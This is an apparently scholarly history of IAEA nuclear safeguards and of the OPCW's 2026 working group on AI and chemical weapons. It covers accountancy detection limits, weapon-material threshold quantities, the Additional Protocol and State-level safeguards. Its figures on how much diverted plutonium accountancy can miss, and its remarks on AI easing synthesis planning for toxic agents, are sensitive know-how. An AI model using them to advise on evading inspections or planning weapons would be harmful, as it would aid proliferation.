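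At the 8,000 kg plant, the alarm level is about 132 kg. A state that took 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%. Inspectors could lower the alarm level until they caught an 8 kg loss 95% of the time, but they would also get an alarm in about 94% of honest years. To catch that loss 95% of the time with only a 5% chance of a false alarm, the operator would have to reduce the total error to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plutonium handled. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) found no such improvement. The IAEA's expected error for reprocessing plants was 1% in Miller's 1990 paper and still 1% in 2001.

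The calculation assumes one balance a year, no cameras or seals, and an error proportional to throughput. It also assumes that the difference centres on zero in years without diversion, which is often untrue because plutonium powder builds up on equipment.

More frequent balances change the result a good deal. With the same 1% error, and ignoring the error in measuring what is still inside the plant, the arithmetic runs as follows:

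| Balances per year | Plutonium per balance | σ | Detectable loss | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg | 33 |
| 12 | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg | 2.7 |
| 52 | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg | 0.6 |

Weekly balances could thus catch a sudden removal of 8 kg, and Miller reached the same conclusion. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, because the operator has to stop the process and clean out the equipment. The IAEA considered four such inventories a year the practical maximum, and most operators would accept only one or two. The alternative is near-real-time accountancy, in which instruments measure the material while the plant runs. Its success depends on how accurately the instruments can measure plutonium in pipes and tanks, and the table does not include that measurement error.

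Frequent balances also work less well against a state that removes material slowly. A state that took 8 kg over a year would remove about 150 g a week, a tenth of the weekly σ. Inspectors would have to add up the weekly results to see a pattern, which would not help if an instrument always erred in the same direction. Fifty-two weekly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would also produce two or three false alarms a year.

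The formula leaves out the protection that seals, cameras and resident inspectors provide. A camera over a spent-fuel pond can record an unreported removal, and a seal on a tank can show that someone has opened it, but cameras and seals cannot cover many of the pipes, valves and pumps in a reprocessing plant. The IAEA said in 1983 that it had no satisfactory way to calculate how much seals, cameras and inspectors add to the probability of detection. The 263 kg figure is therefore the limit of accountancy alone, and a state could not count on removing that much unnoticed. But the IAEA also could not demonstrate that it met the 8 kg goal at such a plant.

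Real plants have had differences on this scale. At a Japanese plant that made fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides, unaccounted-for plutonium had grown to about 69 kg by 1994, mostly because powder had stuck inside the equipment. Lyman reports that the measuring system had an error of about 15%, so even if all the missing plutonium was in the equipment, the IAEA could not exclude a diversion of 8 kg with 95% confidence. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and in November 1996 announced that it had reduced the difference to less than 10 kg.

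A pipe at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant leaked solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium before anyone noticed. The plant's safeguards staff saw the first sign in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began. The leak was an accident, and the European safeguards agency Euratom, not the IAEA, was responsible for checking the plant. But Euratom had the same goal as the IAEA of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a month, and the operator had earlier described its near-real-time accountancy as fully operational.

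### The dispute over the goals

Cochran argues that the IAEA's significant quantities are about eight times too large. The factor of eight comes from comparing the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium with his organisation's estimate that a state with high technical capability needs 1 kg for a 1-kiloton weapon. For a 20-kiloton weapon built with low technical capability, his organisation estimates 6 kg of plutonium or 16 kg of highly enriched uranium. Adding a margin for manufacturing losses brings these amounts fairly close to the IAEA's 8 and 25 kg.

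Much of the disagreement is therefore about what kind of state the goals should guard against. The IAEA acknowledged in its booklet that the nuclear powers could build weapons with much less material, but treated these as special cases it did not need to consider. That is a reasonable assumption for a state making its first weapon in secret, but it weakens as design knowledge spreads.

Cochran accepts SAGSI's estimate that making weapon parts from metal takes 7 to 10 days, and cites as support the Hiroshima bomb, whose last uranium components Los Alamos must have made in nine days or less. Under a one-month detection goal, a state could therefore have its weapon parts before an alarm was due. Cochran also thinks that even a month would be too short for diplomats to stop the state. A stricter goal would solve only the first problem, so he proposes that states without nuclear weapons should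 not hold a significant quantity of such material at all. He also argues that the three-month goal for spent fuel makes little sense in a state with a sizeable reprocessing plant, because the state could divert plutonium that the plant had already separated.

Lyman objected to the probabilities, arguing that the public had learned to tolerate false alarms at airports after the attacks of September 2001 and that plutonium deserved at least as much caution. The 2014 paper he wrote with Kuperman and Sokolow is more guarded. They warn that frequent false alarms interrupt production, and that operators have responded by ignoring alarms or switching the system off. At a plant where σ is 80 kg, the difference between 95% and 99% matters little for an 8 kg loss, because accountancy would not detect the loss at either setting.

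The IAEA had defended its goals in 1983, before these papers, arguing that they have to be technically achievable and politically acceptable. A state could in theory take slightly less than one significant quantity from each of many plants, but governments would not accept the inspections needed to guard against this. At a few plants making low-enriched fuel, the IAEA had set the inspection goal as high as five significant quantities, because a state would still have to enrich the diverted uranium or irradiate it in a reactor, giving inspectors further chances to notice. The IAEA also considered a sudden large diversion unlikely, because a state could legally leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty at three months' notice; North Korea later announced its withdrawal, in 2003.

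These arguments justify inspecting below the ideal, but the published goal still does not accurately describe what inspectors can detect. The IAEA partly acknowledged the gap when it adopted an "accountancy verification goal" for large plants, based on the 3.29σ formula. Kuperman and colleagues describe this as lowering the standard until existing safeguards could satisfy it. The term does not appear in the 1991 Safeguards Criteria or the 2001 glossary. Lyman notes that some people saw its removal as a move towards stricter standards, but he thought it could also hide how poorly accountancy performs.

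### Guidelines that stayed

The accounts from 2005 and 2014 still give the provisional 1977 quantities of 8, 25 and 75 kg. The one clear change loosened the detection time for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, from two to three weeks in 1983 to one month by 2001. Lyman found the goals unchanged since Miller's 1990 paper, which would place the change in the 1980s. In states under integrated safeguards, the IAEA can also accept longer detection times.

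The estimates behind the goals have changed a little more than the goals themselves. By 2001 the IAEA estimated the conversion time for low-enriched uranium at three to twelve months, compared with SAGSI's earlier figure of about a year. The detection time stayed at one year, the upper end of the new range.

The goals also came to matter more than the word "guidelines" suggests. The IAEA used to report each year whether it had met them, according to *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (Heinonen 2017), written by a former head of its safeguards department. In 2000, the IAEA fully met the quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, including material in spent fuel, and the timeliness goal at 85%. It fully met the quantity goal at three out of four reprocessing plants.

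The IAEA counted a goal as met when its inspectors had completed the activities that the Safeguards Criteria prescribed for the facility, so those percentages do not show that inspectors could have detected an 8 kg loss at each of these plants. A missed goal was not evidence of diversion either. Heinonen is concerned that even this information has disappeared from the reports. The 2010 report no longer distinguished between quantity and timeliness, and the 2015 report contained no figures on whether the IAEA had met its goals.

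### Washington's parallel numbers

While SAGSI was working on these figures in 1977, an informal group of US officials from several agencies, convened by the Department of Energy, met to draft criteria for the same purpose. Shea and Smith (1978), in the memo *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles*, explained the group's work to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), where both headed offices. The officials wanted to advise Carl Bennett, whom Shea and Smith call "the US representative to SAGSI", although SAGSI's members now serve as individuals.

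The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency did not finish the text in time for SAGSI's meeting on 28 September. The State Department sent it to US embassies on 23 October, two days before talks in Europe on safeguards. The cable contained the same weights: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in enriched uranium and 75 kg in low-enriched uranium, with 100 kg also acceptable for the last. The other values were stricter than SAGSI's:

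| | US cable, October 1977 | IAEA, on SAGSI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability, plutonium and highly enriched uranium | 95 to 99% | 90 to 95% |
| False-alarm probability | 1 to 5% | Below 5% |
| Detection time, separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium | One week | Two to three weeks (1983) |
| Detection time, irradiated fuel | Two to three months, preferably two | In line with a conversion time of one to three months |

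Shea and Smith told the NRC's commissioners that the numbers came mainly from the disarmament agency, that no formal study supported them, and that nobody had rigorously checked whether they were consistent with each other. At a meeting on 7 October, the NRC's staff had suggested a supporting report, but the other agencies thought there was no time. The administration regarded the figures as desirable goals that the IAEA could not yet reach, and the cable insisted that the goals should not be adjusted to fit current capabilities.

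The NRC's staff raised several objections that later critics and defenders of the goals repeated. They doubted that inspectors could achieve the plutonium goal in any country with a reprocessing plant of 100 tonnes a year or more. The 3.29σ formula supports this doubt. Spent fuel from power reactors contains about 1% plutonium, so such a plant would handle about 1,000 kg a year, and with a 1% error the detectable loss would be about 33 kg, or four significant quantities. The staff also said that some combinations of the proposed probabilities might be virtually impossible. They feared that people would read the goal quantities as amounts a state could take without consequences, and that goals which proved impractical would discredit the idea of setting goals.

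The papers make it hard to credit SAGSI with the weights. Both the IAEA and the US officials used 8 and 25 kg, which matched the threshold amounts in the 1967 United Nations report. The cable came too late to influence the September meeting, but Bennett could have brought the officials' ideas with him earlier in the year. According to the cable, the US mission to the IAEA had received guidance on these matters for the previous two years. Either side could have influenced the other, and other governments may have been doing similar work.

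SAGSI's own contribution is clearer in the remaining numbers. The IAEA credits it with the conversion times and the rule that links them to detection times. The probabilities and the detection time for plutonium that the IAEA adopted were looser than the American proposals, so SAGSI did not simply pass those proposals on. Most importantly, SAGSI put all four numbers into a form that the IAEA could adopt as guidelines for every state. Other governments would have found it much harder to accept figures that one government had drawn up in a few weeks without a study, even though SAGSI's figures were partly the same.

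## SAGSI's part in rebuilding safeguards after Iraq

The detection goals offered little protection against a secret programme like Iraq's. In April 1991 the United Nations Security Council told IAEA inspectors to find and dismantle that programme. Bytchkov and Carlson's *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* quotes the IAEA's safeguards report for 1990, in which the secretariat said it had found no sign that anyone had diverted a significant amount of nuclear material. The finding covered only material that states had placed under safeguards.

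Iraq had begun its programme at Tuwaitha, a research centre where some facilities were already under safeguards. Routine inspections covered only agreed "strategic points" in those facilities, and Iraq moved the work elsewhere as the programme grew. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995) attributes the failure to detect the programme to practical causes, since safeguards agreements had always covered material that a state should have declared as well as material it did declare. Inspectors had a duty to check that declarations were complete but few means of doing so.

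### The first reforms and the request to SAGSI

The secretariat and the Board began rebuilding safeguards without SAGSI. By October 1991 the secretariat had proposed that the Board reaffirm the IAEA's right to special inspections, which go beyond routine ones, and that states report the design of new plants earlier. The Board agreed to both in February 1992. States were to send design information at least 180 days before construction began, whereas some had previously sent it much later. The secretariat also proposed that all states report their trade in nuclear material and equipment, and in February 1993 the Board endorsed voluntary reporting.

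Governments were slow to act on these decisions. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1993), the secretariat had written to 35 states about the new design rules, and eight had agreed to them by September 1993. Eight states had sent in reports on nuclear trade or stocks.

The IAEA was also under pressure to save money. In May 1992 the secretariat told the Board what it had done to cut the cost of safeguards, and from 24 to 26 June it held a brainstorming session on the same subject. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992), the topics included alternative ways of applying safeguards, the difficulty of detecting undeclared facilities, new technology and better use of staff, and communication with member states. After the session Hans Blix, the Director General, decided to ask SAGSI for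 urgent advice. He added six members to the group for this work, an idea that had come up in the Board.

In September 1992 he asked SAGSI to pursue two aims that were hard to reconcile: finding ways to reduce costs, and meeting the new requirements that followed from Iraq without making existing safeguards less effective.

### What SAGSI recommended in April 1993

SAGSI reported on 23 April 1993, seven months after the request. It interpreted cost-effectiveness as the lowest cost consistent with effective safeguards. It also told Blix that the IAEA had to be able to give significant confidence that states with comprehensive agreements had no undeclared nuclear activities. SAGSI saw this as a logical extension of existing safeguards, although it meant a large change in what inspectors did.

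SAGSI wanted the secretariat to develop environmental monitoring and freer access to sites first. Environmental monitoring works because every industrial process loses a little of its material to its surroundings. Inspectors collect soil, water or plants, or wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory tests the samples for traces of uranium and plutonium. The proportions of the isotopes can show what kind of process the traces came from, and whether a plant has enriched uranium above the level its operator declared.

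SAGSI also recommended more use of cameras and measuring instruments that work without an inspector present. The IAEA was already installing such systems at plants making mixed-oxide fuel. SAGSI also made recommendations on cooperation with the national authorities that keep each state's nuclear accounts, and distinguished three levels. At the first, a national authority would prepare data so that inspectors could work faster. At the second, it would share equipment and inspections with the IAEA. At the third, the IAEA would take account of inspections that the authority had carried out itself. The third level would save the most work but make it harder for the IAEA to reach its own conclusions, and SAGSI attached conditions to it.

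The most far-reaching idea was that the IAEA could give up some of its routine inspections of declared material if it became better at finding secret plants. SAGSI's example was the regular visits to check that spent fuel was still at reactors. A state that diverts spent fuel has to reprocess it before it can use the plutonium. If inspectors have good reason to believe that the state has no secret reprocessing plant, they can accept finding out later that fuel is missing.

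SAGSI expected such savings to cover only part of the cost of the new measures. On efficiency, it had mostly offered a principle and did not identify anything the IAEA could cut immediately. This disappointed governments, and *Proactive or Reactive*, Mayhew's study of attempts to reform safeguards, reports that many states noted the lack of concrete ways to make safeguards more efficient.

The headings of SAGSI's report closely followed the secretariat's discussion. Three of its four subjects (new techniques, undeclared facilities and alternative approaches) had been on the agenda of the June 1992 session, and the fourth was cooperation with national authorities. The safeguards department also supported SAGSI's work. SAGSI probably did not think of most of these measures first, and environmental sampling was certainly not new, since IAEA inspectors had begun using it more regularly in Iraq.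 SAGSI contributed by selecting from existing ideas, connecting them, and saying which were urgent.

### Programme 93+2

SAGSI's reports normally stay within the secretariat, but Blix gave the Board the findings of this one in June 1993, in paper GOV/2657. That September he also published a summary of several pages for the General Conference, so outsiders can compare the advice with what followed.

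Most governors, and Blix, thought the recommendations needed more work before anyone could act on them. The Board asked for concrete proposals to develop and test them. In December 1993 the secretariat presented a two-year programme, in GOV/2698, to examine the technical, legal and financial side of each measure. It became known as Programme 93+2. Mayhew points out that the secretariat had a deadline, because the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were to meet in 1995 to decide whether to extend it.

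The secretariat divided the work into seven tasks, which covered the cost of existing safeguards, possible savings, environmental monitoring, wider access and cooperation with national authorities, analysis of information, training, and the final proposals. It added the task on savings to the original plan after the December Board meeting to make its work on costs more visible, which suggests that governments' complaints about costs had some effect.

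Twenty member states offered help, and many of them let the IAEA try out the new methods on their territory. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1994) describes environmental monitoring as one of SAGSI's principal recommendations and gives early results. In Sweden in September 1993, inspectors sampled coastal water, sediment and living matter at 30 places around five nuclear facilities. They could detect nuclear operations up to 20 km away, depending on currents and mixing. Near a research facility they isolated about 10⁻¹⁵ grams of plutonium per litre of seawater, whose isotopes matched the spent-fuel work under way there. The laboratory could distinguish this plutonium from that left by past weapons tests, which was the only kind found in sediment from other places. In South Africa, inspectors took nearly 600 samples at 57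 points.

Australia, Canada, Finland and Sweden agreed to trials of wider access. Each supplied an "expanded declaration" describing its nuclear material and its whole nuclear programme, including research and closed plants. Finland needed about three weeks of one person's time to prepare its declaration, and Canada about two months. By February 1995 inspectors had made 25 visits without notice to places that routine inspections did not cover. They always got in within the two hours that the trial plans allowed, and usually within minutes.

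The trials showed whether the measures could work in a cooperative state at a reasonable cost, but not how a reluctant state would behave, because the hosts had volunteered. Australia's governor told the Board in June 1995 that the countries worried about side effects were those that had not taken part. He took this to mean that experience removed the worries, but the countries with the fewest worries may also have been the most willing to host a trial.

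SAGSI followed the programme throughout, reviewing the plans in November 1993 and the progress in March and November 1994. The IAEA recorded that it had taken SAGSI's comments into account, but the comments were not published, so it is hard to say what SAGSI changed after its first report.

### Part I, Part II and the Additional Protocol

The secretariat presented its proposals to the Board in February 1995, and the Board discussed them in March. Several governors objected to the direction of the programme or to how the chairman summed up the discussion. Brazil insisted that any new obligations had to come through voluntary negotiation, not through "unilateral interpretations" of existing agreements. China wanted a clear statement that stronger safeguards would not interfere unduly with peaceful nuclear activities. The Philippines complained that the new measures would apply only to states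 that had already accepted comprehensive safeguards, leaving out the nuclear powers and the states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board came close to voting on the wording, and the chairman suspended the meeting for 40 minutes to find a compromise.

SAGSI's technical support for the measures could not settle these objections, which were about law and fairness. In May 1995 the secretariat partly answered them by dividing the package into measures it believed it already had the authority to carry out (Part I) and measures it believed it did not (Part II).

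Some measures were split between the two parts. Under Part I, the IAEA could take environmental samples wherever inspectors already had a right of access, but it needed Part II to take them anywhere else. It could ask for a description of research that used nuclear material under Part I, but needed Part II to ask about research that did not. Part I also allowed unannounced inspections at strategic points, but not in other buildings on the same site.

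The division between Part I and Part II was a matter of judgement. Blix told the Board in June that his staff disagreed about how far the IAEA's existing authority went. Greece thought the secretariat could move several items from Part II to Part I, while other governments read the agreements more narrowly. The Board took note of the plan to go ahead with Part I, on the understanding that the secretariat would consult individual states about the details.

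Part II took two more years. After further consultations, which Blix said would include SAGSI, the secretariat drafted a legal text. A committee of governments negotiated the text in four sessions up to April 1997, and the Board approved the model Additional Protocol on 15 May. Mayhew found that the delegates kept largely to technical and legal points and avoided wider political quarrels.

The proposals changed before the committee met. In February 1995 the secretariat wanted states to describe the commercial, industrial and military undertakings near their nuclear sites. By May, after governments had commented, the draft no longer included this item.

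The table sets out where the main measures came from and what became of them.

| Measure | Origin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Special inspections | Secretariat, 1991 | Board reaffirmed the right in February 1992, before SAGSI's advice |
| Early design information | Secretariat, 1991 | Board endorsed it in February 1992 |
| Reports on nuclear trade | Secretariat, 1992 | Voluntary from 1993; the Additional Protocol requires some of them |
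| Environmental sampling | In use in Iraq; SAGSI urged wider use in April 1993 | Part I where inspectors already had access, Part II elsewhere |
| Freer access to sites | SAGSI, April 1993; the secretariat worked out the details | Mostly Part II |
| Expanded declaration | Secretariat and the states hosting trials; SAGSI had asked for more data on state programmes | Divided between Parts I and II |
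| Unattended and remote instruments | Already in use at some plants; SAGSI urged more | Part I |
| More work with national authorities | SAGSI, and the secretariat's existing partnership with Euratom | Mostly Part I, where states cooperate |
| Separate study of savings | Secretariat, after the December 1993 Board | Part of Programme 93+2 |
| Fewer routine inspections in return for better detection of secret plants | SAGSI, April 1993 | Integrated safeguards |
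| Two-week detection time for plutonium and highly enriched uranium in metal form | Secretariat, 1995, while it was referring other parameters to SAGSI | The detection time was still one month in the 2001 glossary |

Documents from the time support Carlson's claim that SAGSI's recommendations led to Programme 93+2, so the claim does not depend on the memories of SAGSI's members. In its papers from 1993 to 1995, the secretariat named SAGSI as the source of the measures the programme was to test, and the Board described them the same way when it asked for proposals.

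The IAEA would probably have adopted some version of the Additional Protocol without SAGSI. The secretariat had been proposing changes since 1991, and it had another reason to continue in 1993, when environmental samples from North Korea pointed to reprocessing that the country had not declared. Without SAGSI, though, the secretariat might have kept submitting its ideas one at a time, as it had until 1992. SAGSI treated them as parts of one system, which made it possible to ask what the IAEA could stop doing in return for the new measures.

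### From the trade to integrated safeguards

When the Board approved the Additional Protocol in May 1997, several governors called on the IAEA to combine the Protocol's new checks with the existing ones. That November, SAGSI advised the secretariat to draw up candidate schemes for doing this without delay, including ones that would change safeguards fundamentally and considered "State-as-a-whole" approaches.

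The trade at the centre of integrated safeguards was already in SAGSI's 1993 report, four years before the governors spoke, so Carlson's statement that the idea originated with SAGSI is stronger than this order of events suggests. Others had taken up the trade in the meantime. At the June 1995 Board meeting, South Korea's representative supported a Finnish suggestion that states accepting more intrusive inspections should have fewer of them. SAGSI therefore has a good claim to have made the first recorded recommendation, though others wanted the change too. Mayhew thinks the secretariat was moving towards it independently.

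Visits to power reactors between the main annual inspections cost about $7 million in 1993, or over $16 million with a share of general costs. Their main purpose was to meet the three-month detection time for spent fuel. By 1995 the secretariat had estimated that doubling the interval between visits would save about $3 million a year in direct costs, less than the roughly $5.2 million a year that environmental sampling alone would cost. Ending the visits would have covered that cost, but only if every state with such reactors had first satisfied the IAEA that it had no secret reprocessing plant.

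Under the integrated safeguards it eventually designed, the IAEA could spend several years checking a state's whole nuclear programme before reducing inspections there. The reductions applied to materials that would need further processing before use in a weapon. Before making them, the IAEA had to conclude that there was no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, a finding that specialists call the broader conclusion. Bytchkov and Carlson stress that this finding falls short of proof, because inspectors who find no indications of a secret plant cannot be certain that there is none.

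The secretariat presented the framework to the Board in 2002 (GOV/2002/8), and the Board took note of it after little discussion. Mayhew attributes this to frequent consultation, the prospect of savings and the goodwill left over from the negotiation of the protocol. The scheme was also attractive to governments because it applied only to states that had accepted the protocol and gave those states something in return.

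### The Safeguards Criteria and the case for differentiation

Until then, inspectors had followed the Safeguards Criteria, which applied the same rules to similar facilities wherever they were. For example, inspectors had to verify a facility's physical inventory at least once a year.

Accounts of who wrote the Criteria differ. A 2014 symposium abstract by the group's chair presents them as an example of SAGSI's work, but Bytchkov and Carlson say the secretariat developed them, at first to measure its own performance for its annual report. In his earlier paper, Carlson says only that SAGSI prepared guidelines for inspections in 1988 and 1989. The secretariat most likely turned SAGSI's general guidance into detailed rules, but none of the three accounts describes the division of labour.

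Uniform rules protected the IAEA against charges of favouritism, but under them most inspectors went to the countries with the most facilities, not necessarily those most likely to cheat. In 1995 South Korea's representative told the Board he understood that 70% of safeguards work went to low-risk facilities, such as ordinary power reactors.

SAGSI's answer was differentiation, which means taking a state's circumstances into account when deciding what to inspect and how intensively. This had a legal basis in paragraph 81 of INFCIRC/153, which had long allowed the IAEA to consider factors such as the state's fuel cycle and the effectiveness of its accounting system. Carlson says that the IAEA had hardly used the paragraph, perhaps because it knew little about a state beyond what its inspectors saw. With expanded declarations, environmental samples, satellite images and a department to analyse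 them, it knew much more. SAGSI called the result "information-driven safeguards".

SAGSI reviewed the Safeguards Criteria comprehensively in 2003 and 2004. According to Carlson, it argued for more remote monitoring, closer cooperation with national authorities, and random or unannounced inspections instead of regular visits. Bytchkov and Carlson date the State-level concept to 2004 and say that plans for individual states later replaced the Criteria.

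Under the state-level concept, analysts trace the routes by which a particular state could obtain material for a weapon, such as diverting declared fuel to a secret reprocessing plant or building a secret enrichment plant. They then choose checks that cover those routes. Two states with identical reactors can therefore have different inspection schedules if only one has the knowledge and equipment to reprocess fuel.

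The timing fits Carlson's account that SAGSI drove this change, but the IAEA has not published the review, and no other public source shows how much of it the secretariat adopted. Jill Cooley, who directed the IAEA division responsible for safeguards concepts, had already described a "State-level approach" as part of integrated safeguards, and evaluating each state as a whole had been one of the aims of Programme 93+2. Carlson himself describes a close collaboration with the secretariat, which is probably nearer the truth than sole authorship by SAGSI, but he was a participant.

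### Infrequent, intensive inspections

By about 2006 SAGSI was looking beyond integrated safeguards, and had proposed its study of infrequent intensive verification.

A simple calculation shows the attraction of surprise. Suppose that an operator misuses a plant for a fraction *f* of the year, and that inspectors make *n* visits at random times without notice. The chance that at least one visit falls within the period of misuse is

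1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If the misuse lasts three months, one random visit has a 25% chance of falling during it, and four visits have a 68% chance. Four visits on known dates might have no chance, because the operator could stop before each one. The secretariat used similar reasoning in 1995 when it argued that a modest number of random inspections could support conclusions about a whole year.

The same formula shows the weakness of infrequent visits. A single visit misses a three-month misuse three times out of four, unless inspectors can find evidence afterwards. If traces of the activity stay in the plant for another six months, a visit could reveal it at any time in a nine-month period, and the chance of arriving within that period is 75%. The inspections would therefore have to be intensive. Inspectors would need time to take samples, examine records and look into parts of the site they normally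 passed by, and even then they might arrive at the right time and find nothing.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors can arrive unannounced. A state that requires a new visa for each visit gets advance warning, and the secretariat had been asking governments for multiple-entry visas since the 1990s.

No public record shows that the IAEA carried out the study or adopted the proposal under that name. Mayhew's history of the reforms does not mention it. Random and short-notice inspections became more important under the newer concepts, but the secretariat had already tested them in Programme 93+2, and INFCIRC/153 had allowed unannounced inspections from the beginning, so the parts of the idea that survived are older than the proposal. SAGSI may have studied the rest and dropped it, or the secretariat may have decided against it, perhaps because a rare but exhaustive inspection would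 look too much like an accusation to governments.

### The State-level concept before the Board

The State-level concept had been in use for about eight years when governments complained in 2012 about the lack of explanation and of Board approval. Russia, the most outspoken, was concerned about the use of information from other governments, which could include intelligence.

Brazil had made a similar objection in 1995, arguing that the IAEA should not create obligations by interpretation. But the Board had accepted integrated safeguards in 2002 with little argument, although they too involved planning for each state as a whole. One important difference was that integrated safeguards were open only to states with an Additional Protocol and generally led to fewer inspections, whereas the State-level concept could apply under every kind of safeguards agreement. A state without a protocol could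 not expect fewer inspections under the concept, and might reasonably ask whether the secretariat was trying to gain the powers in a protocol the state had declined to sign.

The Director General, by then Yukiya Amano, sent the Board a report on the concept in August 2013. Many governments still wanted more detail, so he provided a longer supplementary document a year later. In it he assured them that the concept was no substitute for an Additional Protocol and would not give the IAEA the protocol's wider access in states that had not accepted one. He also listed six factors that the secretariat would consider, including the state's fuel cycle, the competence of its accounting authority and its cooperation with inspectors. The list partly addressed the fear of political judgements, since it did not include a government's foreign policy or alliances. Governments could still argue about how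 the secretariat would assess a factor such as cooperation.

SAGSI's support seems to have made little difference to this dispute. The main objections concerned legal authority, sources of information and equal treatment, on which a technical group had no special standing. There is also no good evidence that SAGSI's confidential role caused the suspicion, and its reports were just as confidential when the Board accepted integrated safeguards in 2002.

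Confidentiality may still have deprived the secretariat of a chance to hear and address objections early. In 1993 governments received SAGSI's main findings, complained about the missing savings, and saw the secretariat add a task on costs. They had two years to raise objections before anyone asked them to accept Part I. The State-level concept had no comparable stage in which the Board examined the experts' reasoning and asked the secretariat for more work.

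Several years before the dispute, Carlson warned that conclusions based on expert judgement would be credible only if states understood the process, believed that the IAEA applied it to a proper standard, and were satisfied that it exercised its judgement in a disciplined way. He added that SAGSI had been considering how to make safeguards more transparent to member states. The complaints of 2012 suggest that the secretariat had not ensured that states understood the process.

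The alternative, open discussion among governments, had a poor record at the time. In 2005 the Board accepted a United States proposal to create an advisory committee on safeguards and verification, usually called Committee 25. Some states agreed only on condition that it would not duplicate SAGSI's work. The secretariat gave the committee specific proposals on satellite images, environmental sampling and information about nuclear trade, but by early 2007 the committee had not agreed on any recommendations. Mayhew blames its vague mandate, quarrels over nuclear disarmament and the aftermath of the American invasion of Iraq. The committee's failure helps explain why Carlson doubted that the Board would make good use of SAGSI's reports.

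The committee that negotiated the Additional Protocol was also made up of governments, and it succeeded. It worked from a draft text after years of trials and consultation, when most states agreed on the problem. The secretariat could therefore have shown governments SAGSI's reasoning on the State-level concept without asking a committee to design the concept from scratch. It is unknown whether SAGSI ever advised this, because the public accounts of its work on the concept come from people who served on it or worked with it.

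## How an OPCW temporary working group produces advice

The OPCW's working groups leave a much fuller public record than SAGSI does. For the Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence, which worked through 2025 and reported in March 2026, outsiders can compare what the Director-General asked with what the experts advised. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group's report, examines how AI affects the control of chemical weapons. The group's task did not include how inspectors might check AI systems themselves, and the members noted that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

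### The Director-General's question

A group begins when the Director-General requests one. Hotchkiss and Clapham write in *Temporary working groups of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board* that he does this when a subject needs closer study than the board's general monitoring allows. He draws up the terms of reference in consultation with the group's chair and often gives the group two years. No government has to approve the terms. The Director-General can therefore prevent a study by not requesting it, and his wording of the questions largely decides what the experts discuss.

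The board had been raising the subject of AI for years. In 2018 it gave big data, informatics and AI a separate section in its report for the review of the Convention, and recommended that the board and the secretariat keep assessing them. It held a two-day workshop in June 2022, and in 2023 it urged the OPCW to follow AI-assisted chemistry closely. In April 2024 the Director-General brought ten outside experts, two of them board members, to The Hague for two days. He announced the working group to the Executive Council that July, three months before a global conference on AI in Rabat, although the OPCW (2025) later described the group as building on that conference's momentum.

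The terms of reference listed six technical areas, ranging from software that plans chemical syntheses to the training of inspectors. For each, the members had to explain what AI had made possible, what limits remained, and which outside factors would speed up or slow its use. Other questions concerned the OPCW's own work, such as which AI applications were mature enough for it to adopt and how AI might help or hinder verification. Outside experts need a request from the Director-General before they can assess his inspectors' methods, and he made that request by including these questions.

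### Members and money

The group had 15 members from 14 states. They came from the board, universities, the technology and chemical industries, and the armed forces. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, a member of the board, chaired the group, and Hajar Mousannif was vice-chair. Because the Director-General creates the group, he can also influence its membership and therefore the range of views its members have to reconcile.

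A working group usually needs donors because the OPCW's regular budget does not cover extra meetings. In their acknowledgements, the members of the AI group thanked the European Union and the United States for financial support and China for hosting a meeting in Shanghai. They gave no sums and did not mention the board's trust fund. The regular budget presumably covered the OPCW staff and interns who organised the work.

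Donors have no formal say in the text, but they can influence whether a group meets, how often and where. This group's support came from governments that compete over AI, which made it less likely that one of them would steer the group.

### A year of meetings and a consensus text

The members met informally online in January 2025 and held their first full meeting from 9 to 11 April (OPCW, *Summary of the First Meeting*, 2025). The second was in Shanghai from 24 to 26 June, at a centre for AI cooperation between China and the other BRICS countries (OPCW, *Summary of the Second Meeting*, 2025). Mousannif led the third and last full meeting, from 16 to 18 September, because the chair could not attend (OPCW, *Summary of the Third Meeting*, 2025). From March to November the members also met online every two weeks, since three meetings would have been too few to keep up with the field.

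The working group heard 26 presentations: 13 by invited experts, 10 by members and three by secretariat staff from the divisions responsible for verification and inspections. The staff explained what inspectors needed and what they could not do in practice. Their involvement probably made the advice more practical, but it also gave the secretariat a chance to promote projects it already wanted. The board's secretary, Peter Hotchkiss, is also on the OPCW's staff.

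Four subgroups divided the six technical areas. Scientists from Australia, South Korea and South Africa and an Austrian colonel led the subgroups. Each subgroup prepared findings and recommendations, which the whole group then had to accept by consensus, so one determined member could delay a sentence or get it softened. A smaller group of members met in December to draft the final report. Members also used AI tools and described how in an annex.

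### What the group found about chemistry

In the past, making a nerve agent took more than a published recipe. Much of the skill lies in choosing conditions, solving problems as they arise and scaling up, which chemists learn through practice. Retrosynthesis software works backwards from a target molecule to simpler starting materials. With AI trained on large collections of known reactions, it can now propose whole routes and suitable conditions. The group concluded that such tools make planning a synthesis faster and less technically demanding. The user still has to obtain the starting materials and equipment.

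AI can also propose the target molecule. In 2022, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues showed that a commercial drug-discovery model, with its settings changed, could generate tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, including some related to known warfare agents. These were software predictions, a long way from a usable weapon, but they showed that someone could search for toxic molecules with less expertise than before.

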